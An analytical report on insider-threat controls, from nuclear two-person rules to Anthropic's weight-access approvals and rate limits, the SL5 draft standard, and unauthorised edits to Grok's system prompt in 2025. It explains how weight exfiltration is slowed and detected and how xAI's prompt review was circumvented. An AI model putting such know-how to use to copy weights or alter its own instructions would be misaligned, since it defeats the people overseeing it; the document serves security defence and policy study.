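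The auditors did not choose the sites at random, and their findings on seven measures don't show how well the other 33 worked. The redactions also hide nearly all the numbers, and users with special access are a broader group than system administrators, so the published text can't show whether Alexander achieved his 90% cut. But the audit is good evidence that an organisation can announce a control, and even report it as complete, long before it works. An AI company that promises to restrict access to its models should use the system's own permissions to count the people with access, use the same definition each time, and let an outsider repeat the count.

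### Two qualified people and a coded lock

The US military is more specific about what the second person must be able to do. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the safety and control of nuclear weapons, calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must understand the task and be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. A mechanic accompanied by a clerk would not meet the rule, because the clerk might not realise that the mechanic was disabling a safety device.

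The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out how two-person control works for nuclear weapons. Units mark "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. Both members of a team need reliability screening, safety training and an assignment to the task. If one starts to do something wrong, the other must act immediately to stop it and then report it. A guard who controls the entrance may not form a team with someone inside, and neither may two people who both have only interim clearance.

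The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone person in a no-lone zone could have tampered with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. This lets supervisors find a weakness before anyone exploits it. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have tampered with a weapon in that time. An emergency that immediately threatens people or a weapon can justify departing from the two-person rule, but an exercise cannot.

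Screening covers a person's background, health, personnel file and qualifications, and includes an interview. Reviews continue after the appointment, and people who no longer meet the standard lose their nuclear duties. People with "Sigma 14" access can see sensitive information about how someone could defeat a nuclear weapon's controls, so a Department of Defense directive bars them from any two-person team that could give access to a weapon.

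Coded locks protect against two people who decide to cooperate. A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Missile crews likewise need a code from outside, so two officers who agree to launch without an order still lack the code. The Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to submarine missiles only in 1997, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Before then, crews that had lost contact with their commanders were still technically able to launch, so protection depended on procedure and on the need for several officers to take part.

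Land-based missiles also require agreement between crews. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. After checking that an order is genuine, the two officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes are enough to launch.

The number of votes balances the risk of an unauthorised launch against the risk that a genuine order fails. Suppose that each crew has a 1% chance of being willing to launch without an order and a 90% chance of being able to carry out a real one, and that the crews are independent. If one vote were enough, the chance that some crew would be willing to launch without an order would be 4.9%. Requiring two votes reduces this to about 0.1%, while a real order still succeeds 99.95% of the time. Requiring all five votes would almost eliminate the first risk, but a real order would succeed only

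0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. These numbers are invented and leave out the coded locks. A company that requires several people to approve an emergency shutdown or the release of a model faces the same choice.

### What a record without disasters can prove

Nobody is publicly known to have launched or detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority. This is weak evidence of how often two-person control would stop a determined insider, because governments don't publish the number of attempts.

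If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts to get around the rule succeeded 63% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance that three attempts all failed. With 300 attempts, a 1% success rate would leave about the same chance. A perfect record would therefore prove very little after three attempts but be impressive after 300 serious ones. If nobody had tried, the record would be no evidence that the rule can stop an attempt, although the rule might have deterred people.

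The rule also operates alongside screening, armed guards and locks, so the record cannot show which of them prevented theft or unauthorized detonation. A count of how often one person was left alone where two were required, per thousand tasks, would be more informative, because such lapses happen more often than attempts to steal or detonate a weapon. The count would still depend on colleagues reporting one another.

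Ordinary checks have failed in the nuclear force. A U.S. Air Force investigation confirmed that in August 2007 a bomber unit allowed an unauthorised transfer of nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Nobody was trying to steal them. A second person doesn't help if everyone assumes someone else has already checked.

Failures outside the nuclear world are easier to study. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a 2004 robbery at Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26m. This could have worked even if both managers were entirely honest, so better screening would not have helped.

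Insiders also conspire willingly. In one database of major crimes, conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of cases. That would be a poor estimate for a site with two-person control, where a thief is less likely to succeed alone and so has more reason to recruit a partner. In 1998, several insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

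### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which was responsible for 150 nuclear missiles, had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The tests covered how to handle messages about targeting and launching the missiles.

*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reported that the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators identified 100 officers who might have been involved and cleared nine. Another nine cases went to the Air Force's criminal investigators, and the remaining 82 officers faced discipline. Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the centre of the cheating and sent answers by text message. One message included a photograph of a classified answer.

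The officers had passed the reliability screening, and their daily work depended on each checking the other. But the Air Force discovered the cheating only because it was investigating an unrelated drug case. At first it identified one officer who had shared answers with 16 others, and 17 more who admitted knowing about it. None of them had reported it, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

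Many of the officers may have considered the cheating normal. The Observer-Reporter describes evidence that instructors in California had led trainees to expect help with tests once they reached their bases. Investigators thought the standards at Malmstrom almost certainly predated its current commanders. The Air Force removed nine of those commanders, and the senior officer at the base resigned. Investigators found no sign of cheating at the other two missile bases.

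The cheating shows that a screened group can conceal misconduct for two years when everyone has something to gain and no one wants to report a friend. It does not show that the officers would have helped one another to launch a missile, which is a far bigger step than sharing test answers, and the coded locks would still have been an obstacle. The cheating also weakened the two-person rule because each officer must be competent enough to recognise a colleague's mistake, and the Air Force could no longer rely on the test scores to establish that.

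### The president needs no second person

The two-person rule binds the officers who carry out a launch order, but the president can give one alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, he may consult advisers but does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule him. The codes he carries only confirm his identity.

One reason is speed, since a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten to decide. Presidential control was also originally a safeguard, because President Truman wanted to prevent generals from deciding to use atomic weapons themselves. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that later reforms still focused on rogue commanders and accidents.

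Officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine senior officers simply obeying one. If the president demanded a strike without an evident crisis, officers would have time to ask questions and bring in the president's advisers. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

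Launch crews have much less opportunity to object. They can confirm that an order is authentic, but they don't know why the president gave it, so they have almost no basis for judging whether it is legal. Under the two-vote system, a launch can also go ahead despite a few refusals. Two-person control over the weapons therefore does little to prevent a president from misusing them, and AI companies face the same problem with their executives.

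In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order. The officers had no legal duty to follow that instruction if the president ordered otherwise. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Limiting the restriction to first use would leave more room for a rapid response to an attack.

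### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Engineers who add spare components assume that one component's failure does not affect the others, but people in a group affect one another.

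A single failure can defeat several guards at once. Each added guard is also another potential insider, who could help attackers by disabling colleagues or letting the attackers in. Bunn and Sagan later cited a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards may also shirk because they expect someone else to notice a problem. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

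Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that these effects could occur but questioned their size. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If each guard's chance is *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* guards succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

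With two guards, *p* falls to 60%, so the group's chance of success is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. By the sixth guard, *p* reaches zero. Bunn showed that the result changes if each added guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the group's chance under his alternatives.

| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 5% |
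|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every version. The versions differ on the third and later guards, and Bunn found no public data that could settle the question. He considered the proportional versions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, which suggests that people with experience don't expect additional guards to be useless after the first few.

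Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, but a larger force may stand and fight. One traitor among five guards could decide a battle against three attackers, while one among 20 probably could not. And a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. But he added that expanding a force in a hurry can mean longer shifts, less training and weaker background checks.

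*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation, which supported two of his three mechanisms. In the simulation, shared failures could make a larger guard force less secure, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the effect of shared failures. These results show that the argument is coherent, but not how strong the effects are among real guards.

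Bunn suggested measuring them in exercises, in which mock attackers try to break into a site and both sides carry harmless weapons like those in laser tag. American nuclear sites already run such tests. But the guards know when a test is taking place, so they are probably less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night shift.

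## Access to model weights: Anthropic's two-party control and the SL5 draft standard

Armed forces guard weapons that hardly anyone needs to touch, but model weights are in constant use. Servers read them every time a customer asks a question, and engineers have to test, retrain and maintain the models. An AI company that wants to require two people for every access therefore has to decide which kinds of access count.

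Anthropic published its approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included more than 100 new security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The two most relevant to insiders are a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

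### A key, a reason and a second person

An employee who needs access to the weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a thief cannot copy the way they could copy a password.
2. The employee gives a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The permission lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically.

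Making permissions expire reduces the time during which engineers can access the weights. Suppose forty engineers each need the weights for four hours a month. Permanent permission would give them a combined 40 × 730 = 29,200 hours of access a month, while temporary permission would give them 160. An engineer's login stolen at a random moment would then give access to the weights about 0.5% of the time, and the security team would have far less activity to examine. Expiry protects less against a dishonest engineer, who can choose when to request access.

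The security key guards against impersonation, but the risk that someone will approve a request out of friendship, fear or inattention depends on who the approver is. Anthropic's description leaves open whether the requester can choose that person and whether the two may work in the same team. Its February 2026 risk report mentions only "a second employee" and withholds part of the description for public safety. Withholding details may well hinder attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how independent the second person is.

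The Air Force's nuclear rule also requires the second person to stay, watch and understand the work. Anthropic's published steps require a second person to approve access, but not to watch how it is used. An engineer given access for a good reason could use the same session for something else, so logs and limits on outbound data have to guard against that.

The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights, and most of them work better against outsiders than against insiders. Hardware keys, approved laptops, hourly re-authentication and a ban on requests from unknown networks all hinder an outsider who has stolen a password. An insider already has the key, the laptop and access to a known network. The main controls that still restrain an insider are the second approval, the limits on outbound data, central monitoring, and a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's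 perimeter.

Anthropic also planned in October 2024 to plant fake model weights in its systems as bait, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so anyone who does draws attention immediately. The bait could catch a curious insider as well as an intruder, but it is less likely to catch an insider who knows which files are real.

### Making a large file slow to steal

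Anthropic calls its limit on outbound data more unusual and experimental than the other controls. It exploits the size of the weights, which run to several terabytes. The time needed to move a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For a model of 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, that gives

2,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

2,000,000 MB ÷ 0.1 MB per second = 20,000,000 seconds ≈ 231 days

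At the higher speed, a thief who starts on Friday evening could have the whole model by Monday morning. At the lower speed, a week of undetected copying would yield about 60 gigabytes, or 3% of the weights, which would not run by themselves. The company would have months to notice before the copy was complete, and by then it might have replaced the model with a better one.

These speeds are invented, since Anthropic has not published its limit. A company could choose its own by asking how much it can afford to lose before it notices. If *S* is the size of the model, *T* the time needed to detect a theft and *f* the largest fraction that may leave in that time, then

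highest safe speed = *f* × *S* ÷ *T*

With a 2-terabyte model, three days to detect a theft and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is about 390 kilobytes a second. If the company takes a month to notice, it has to cut the limit to a tenth of that.

Ordinary work can often fit under a low data-rate limit because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 17,000 words of English text per second. A popular service needs more than that, and images and research data need much more, so companies can't apply the lowest limit everywhere.

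The limit also has to apply to all routes combined, because someone using ten connections at 100 kilobytes a second each could copy out the same model in 23 days. Nor does it stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, as the NSA's experience with removable media suggests. Network limits therefore do little against the people who service the machines unless the machines are physically secured.

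In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had broken most other defences would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. Setting up the limits had already required the company to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. That benefit is plausible at any limit, because staff need to know about traffic before they can cap it.

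### What "sophisticated" means

About a week before activating the new protections, Anthropic changed its policy to narrow the range of insiders they were meant to stop. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people working for a foreign government. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

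The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither kind of access. A skilled hacker in the accounts department is therefore a basic insider. Dana, the invented engineer with read access to the stored models, is a sophisticated insider even if Dana doesn't know how to cover their tracks.

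Two-party control governs people who can request access to the weights, but Anthropic does not claim to be well protected against those same people. Although the control may still stop many of them, the company does not present it as sufficient.

Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people the exclusion covers. If it includes everyone who works with the weights other than through a restricted interface, it could cover much of the technical staff. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot withstand an engineer's misuse of their own access may struggle to withstand a gang that has stolen it. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised crime. The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before declaring that it had met it, which raised the question of whether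 it could have met the old one.

Anthropic called the revision minor because it thought theft by such insiders contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The main danger was that people with basic technical training would use a model to help make biological or similar weapons. Such people are unlikely to have an accomplice with access to the weights. Controls such as hardware keys and expiring permissions also partly address the concern about stolen accounts, since a gang with an engineer's password would still need the engineer's key and a colleague's approval.

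The reply is reasonable for a model whose main danger is misuse by amateurs. It gets weaker as models become valuable to rival companies and governments, which can recruit or blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) itself accounted for this by requiring at least the next level of security, designed to prevent theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

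Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, but kept the exclusion. The risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4, has the same ten controls and the same exclusion. In it, Anthropic explains that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had achieved. This is a franker reason than the one from 2025, which concerned what the model's risks required rather than what the company could do.

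*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, summarises the company's second general risk report, which again puts sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It expected the problem to get harder, partly because it was using more data centres with uneven security, and partly because closing other ways to copy a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive. The published version again lists ten controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out.

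Anthropic's goals, updated on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026), address insiders more directly. By January 2027 the company wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. By July 2027 it wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements, which now includes the physical security of data centres. This monitoring would stop a theft only if someone acted on the alarm before the copy was complete.

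An incident in April 2026 showed that protecting the weights alone does not prevent unauthorized use of a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so the incident did not test the second approval.

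### RAND's five levels

Anthropic's policy sorts insiders by their access. RAND, an American research institute, proposed a widely used alternative in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attacker each has to defeat.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
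| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable such institutions |

SL3 includes insiders alongside organised crime. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers organised crime but only some insiders, so the two are not equivalent despite their similar numbers.

The levels also help in comparing companies, though other leading developers have published different kinds of information. In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to storage containing sensitive weights in its research systems needed approval from more than one person, and that network controls let data out only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic's limit applies to the amount of data leaving rather than its destination, so a company could use both controls. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety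 Framework, from May 2024, related its security levels to RAND's. One level would prevent anyone outside the core research group from accessing the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need. This was a plan for more dangerous models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were describing controls they said they already used. The three descriptions are not enough to determine which company's weights are hardest for an insider to steal.

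### The SL5 draft: work on the weights without holding them

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, has proposed a more demanding design. It aims to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as a preliminary version 0.1, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1bn over several years. Such an attacker could bribe or threaten many employees.

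The draft first requires the whole research network to be cut off from the internet. Within that network, the machines that work directly on the most sensitive models are kept in smaller isolated areas called "weight enclaves", each occupying a single building. A physical limit on each enclave's connection prevents large amounts of data from leaving, even if every other defence fails. Data too large for that connection has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

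Only software that the company has approved and digitally signed may run in an enclave. The signature is a code that lets the machines confirm that nobody has altered the program since approval. A researcher who wants to try a new training method writes the program elsewhere, and the company tests it before signing it. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher cannot open a session and type commands as they go. This removes the main weakness of Anthropic's published procedure, in which a person who gains access may be able to do several things once inside.

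Signing moves some of the risk to whoever controls the signatures. If the researcher who wrote a program could also sign it, one person could approve it alone. Clark and Wilson saw the same problem with the person who maintains the list of permissions. Signed programs that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations to extract data.

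The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on their access to protected models and critical systems. Vetting rises from basic background checks to interviews with the person and their references. Monitoring rises from periodic checks to close observation of work on restricted systems. People at the top level also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

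Sensitive operations on the weights then need two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this with a shared secret that neither person knows in full. As a toy example, suppose the key to the weights is the number 7,314. The system gives one custodian a random number, 2,859, and the other the remainder:

7,314 − 2,859 = 4,455

Adding the two numbers recovers the key. Neither number alone reveals it, provided the system draws the first at random from the whole range and wraps around when the subtraction goes below zero. Real keys are much longer but work the same way. The machine should add the numbers internally, because if the two custodians saw the full key even once, each could write it down and later act alone.

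The draft also lets only SenL-5 staff enter the protected areas without an escort, and it requires two authorised people to be there at all times. Visitors, suppliers and SenL-4 staff need a SenL-5 escort who stays with them, and the company logs what they do. Double doors at each entrance stop anyone from following a colleague in. These rules are closer to the Air Force's no-lone zones than to the NSA's early reforms, which put two people at the door but left equipment racks unlocked.

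Both rules still fail if the two people collude. The NIST guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating who approves requests to reduce that risk, which fits the bribery experiments, where changing partners weakened corrupt relationships. But a top level with demanding vetting will probably have few members, and a small group can't rotate much. The narrow connection and the signed software provide protection here that a third signature would not, because they limit what two custodians can remove even after approving each other's requests.

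Thiergart and colleagues are doubtful about vetting because a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government that issues security clearances. They leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves well enough against a hostile state. If not, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites, or may have to carry storage devices between them.

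### The cost in speed

The most serious objection to controls like these is that they could slow research enough to put a company behind its rivals. Researchers at AI companies test many small ideas and discard most of them. If each test needs a colleague's approval, or a review and a signature, a researcher who would have tried ten variations in an afternoon may try two. A company that falls behind could lose customers and staff, and the most careful developer might end up with the least influence over how the technology develops. Frequent harmless requests also encourage people to approve out of habit.

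How much time the controls take depends on how many people need the weights themselves. Suppose that 200 researchers each make two requests a day and wait 15 minutes for an answer. They lose

200 × 2 × 15 minutes = 100 hours a day

If engineers instead use a managed interface, which runs approved operations on the model and returns only the results, perhaps ten of them still need direct access twice a week. At the same 15 minutes each time, the whole company spends five hours a week waiting.

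Most of Dana's work would fit this arrangement. Dana uploads 1,000 test questions, and the service loads the new model, answers them and returns the answers. At 500 words each, the answers total about 3 megabytes, which takes 30 seconds to send at 100 kilobytes a second. Sending the weights at that rate would take 231 days. Dana does not need read access to the storage, and removing it would add almost no delay. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included easy-to-use research tools of this kind that would give no direct access to the weights.

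The answer is less convincing for some other jobs. People who study a model's internal workings may need huge quantities of intermediate numbers and often don't know what they are looking for until they see it, so a ban on interactive work in the enclave would hurt them more than it hurts Dana. Engineers who move a model between data centres have to copy all of it. These exceptions are rare enough for a second person to examine each one properly.

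Whoever builds and maintains the interface could add a function that exports the weights, so reviewing changes to this software is as important as approving access. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code around its weights and security systems, along with signatures that identify who made each change. It uses Claude to help with routine reviews and says these measures have not significantly slowed its engineers.

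Full isolation is harder. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a project to simulate, on a very small scale, how its researchers would work under extreme security, using isolated networks with a few tightly limited outside connections. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and was running real tasks in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. It had done less on the corresponding physical security, but planned to move some of the systems that answer users' requests into isolated environments soon.

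Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost productivity. It has required a second approval for direct access to model weights since 2025, which suggests that a company can do this and still compete at the frontier. It is unknown whether a company could still compete with its entire research network disconnected, and the people who would have to make that work had doubts.

### What outsiders have checked

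Nearly everything public about these controls comes from the companies that operate them, including Anthropic's accounts of its second approval, its data limits and its ten controls. These accounts are still useful because a former employee or a leak could expose a specific claim as false, and because Anthropic has admitted weaknesses it could have hidden. In May 2025, for example, it said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It would be useful to know how many exceptions there were.

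Anthropic holds several security certifications that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors for such certifications check whether a company has a sensible security programme and follows it, but they do not generally try to establish whether a determined engineer could steal a particular set of weights. Outside experts also audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. A design audit can show that a second approval would work if staff used it as intended, but most of the problems the NSA's auditors found were in how staff had carried out sound designs.

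Anthropic also hires people to attack its systems and says it will keep having outsiders assess how well the controls work. The detailed results of those tests of weight security are not public. Anthropic has published results from a different exercise, in which a staff member of METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three weeks trying to get past its monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Equally detailed findings about weight security would be harder to publish without helping a thief, but the company could release an outsider's overall verdict.

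According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. Without revealing how any security control works, a reviewer could answer the most important questions about insiders: how many people can request access to the weights, how often approvers refuse, how many exceptions remain open, and whether anyone can choose their own approver.

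The SL5 draft has even fewer results to support it. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to it, but the draft states that their names do not imply endorsement. It sets out what a company should build. An outside team could test its strongest features, the narrow connection and the ban on unsigned software, by trying to extract a dummy file the size of a model.

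## Changes to a live model's instructions: the Grok incidents of 2025

Limiting outbound data slows the theft of model weights, but it doesn't stop someone from editing the system prompt. Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Many people saw the results because Grok answers questions on X, the social network Musk controls, where anyone can bring it into a public conversation.

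### February: an instruction that users could read

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, an X user who posts as "Wyatt Walls" shared screenshots of the model's instructions. According to VentureBeat, one was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Before that, Grok's answers had listed both men as leading sources of misinformation on X.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on 23 February, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2025). He blamed an employee who thought the line would help and added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed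 the change as soon as people pointed it out. He did not name the employee or say when the line went live, but it can't have affected Grok 3 for more than about a week, because the model had only been out that long.

xAI let users see Grok's prompts, so users found the line quickly, and Babuschkin thought this showed the system working as it should. But one person had been able to change what Grok told every user, and the company had relied on outsiders to notice.

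Others doubted that removing the line had restored Grok's earlier behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected that xAI had used other methods, such as fine-tuning. The tests don't prove that, since a chatbot's answers also vary with the wording of a question and the search results it finds.

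### May: a review that someone got around

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. People had asked about a television service's new name and a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. The Decoder reports that Aric Toler of the New York Times was the first to document the behaviour, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC then reproduced it. This time people could notice the problem without reading the prompt, because the answers were so plainly out of place.

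In an explanation that VentureBeat reprinted in full, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" was made to the prompt of Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that Wednesday. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

The replies stopped within a few hours of the public noticing, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many were deleted. xAI did not say exactly when it reversed the change. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) places the fix on Wednesday, so the change probably lasted less than a day. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday.

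The company did not say who made the change, what the new text was, or how it got past the review. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, obtained a response from Grok that purported to quote the exact instruction. That instruction would have required Grok to accept the claim as real. Both that response and Grok's posts blaming a "rogue employee" are weak evidence, because chatbots often invent such details.

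Some people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and often makes similar claims. The day before, he had shared a post saying that each of the white crosses beside a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about the post, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculates that Musk was behind the change, but admits having no proof and adds that employees might have acted on his behalf. Who was behind the change matters for the choice of control, because a required reviewer can stop an employee who acts alone but may not stop an owner who can give orders to both the employee and the reviewer.

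"Circumvented" could also mean that the person edited the live prompt directly, approved their own change or used an emergency procedure. In each case, xAI's software accepted a change that the company's rules prohibited, much as Société Générale's software accepted accounting adjustments from traders.

### Why a few lines are enough

xAI's software puts the system prompt in front of each message a user sends to Grok, then passes both to the model. An edit to the prompt therefore affects all users as soon as the servers load the new text, without a training run. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone would edit the system prompt if they wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly and didn't care what else the edit affected.

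Other methods take more work. In 2024, Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer explains that the company's researchers first had to find the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the bridge and then amplify them.

Prompt edits are fast but imprecise. Golbeck thought someone had meant Grok to give a set answer about South Africa but had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far too often. If she is right, a more careful edit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

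Suppose that xAI's staff read 500 random answers every hour. If a clumsy instruction spoils a fifth of all answers, they will see about 100 bad ones in the first hour. Now suppose that Dana adds a line recommending the sister's software firm, and that only one question in 5,000 asks for a supplier. The chance that the staff see even one affected answer in an hour is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

and that answer would look like an ordinary recommendation. Comparing the live prompt with the approved text would reveal either edit immediately.

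Editing the system prompt can also weaken a model's protections. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) listed system prompts among its safeguards because they tell Grok to refuse requests for help with serious crimes. xAI also uses training and separate filters, so deleting that instruction would remove only one of these safeguards.

### What happened to xAI's three remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

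xAI began publishing Grok's instructions at once. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July, users saw that xAI had told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased, and accused the company of tilting it to the right. Nobody suggested that this change was unauthorised, but publication let outsiders object to a decision they would otherwise have had to infer from Grok's answers.

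A much more serious failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to code that fed into the X chatbot restored old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic comments. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said the effect was unintended, but someone could have made a malicious change in the same way.

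All three remedies fell short. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that xAI blamed a line that had never appeared in its published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison criticised the company for updating the public copy by hand and suggested that the copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Any code review had failed to reveal that the old instructions would return. The monitoring team either missed the posts or took most of a day to stop them. xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping it identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

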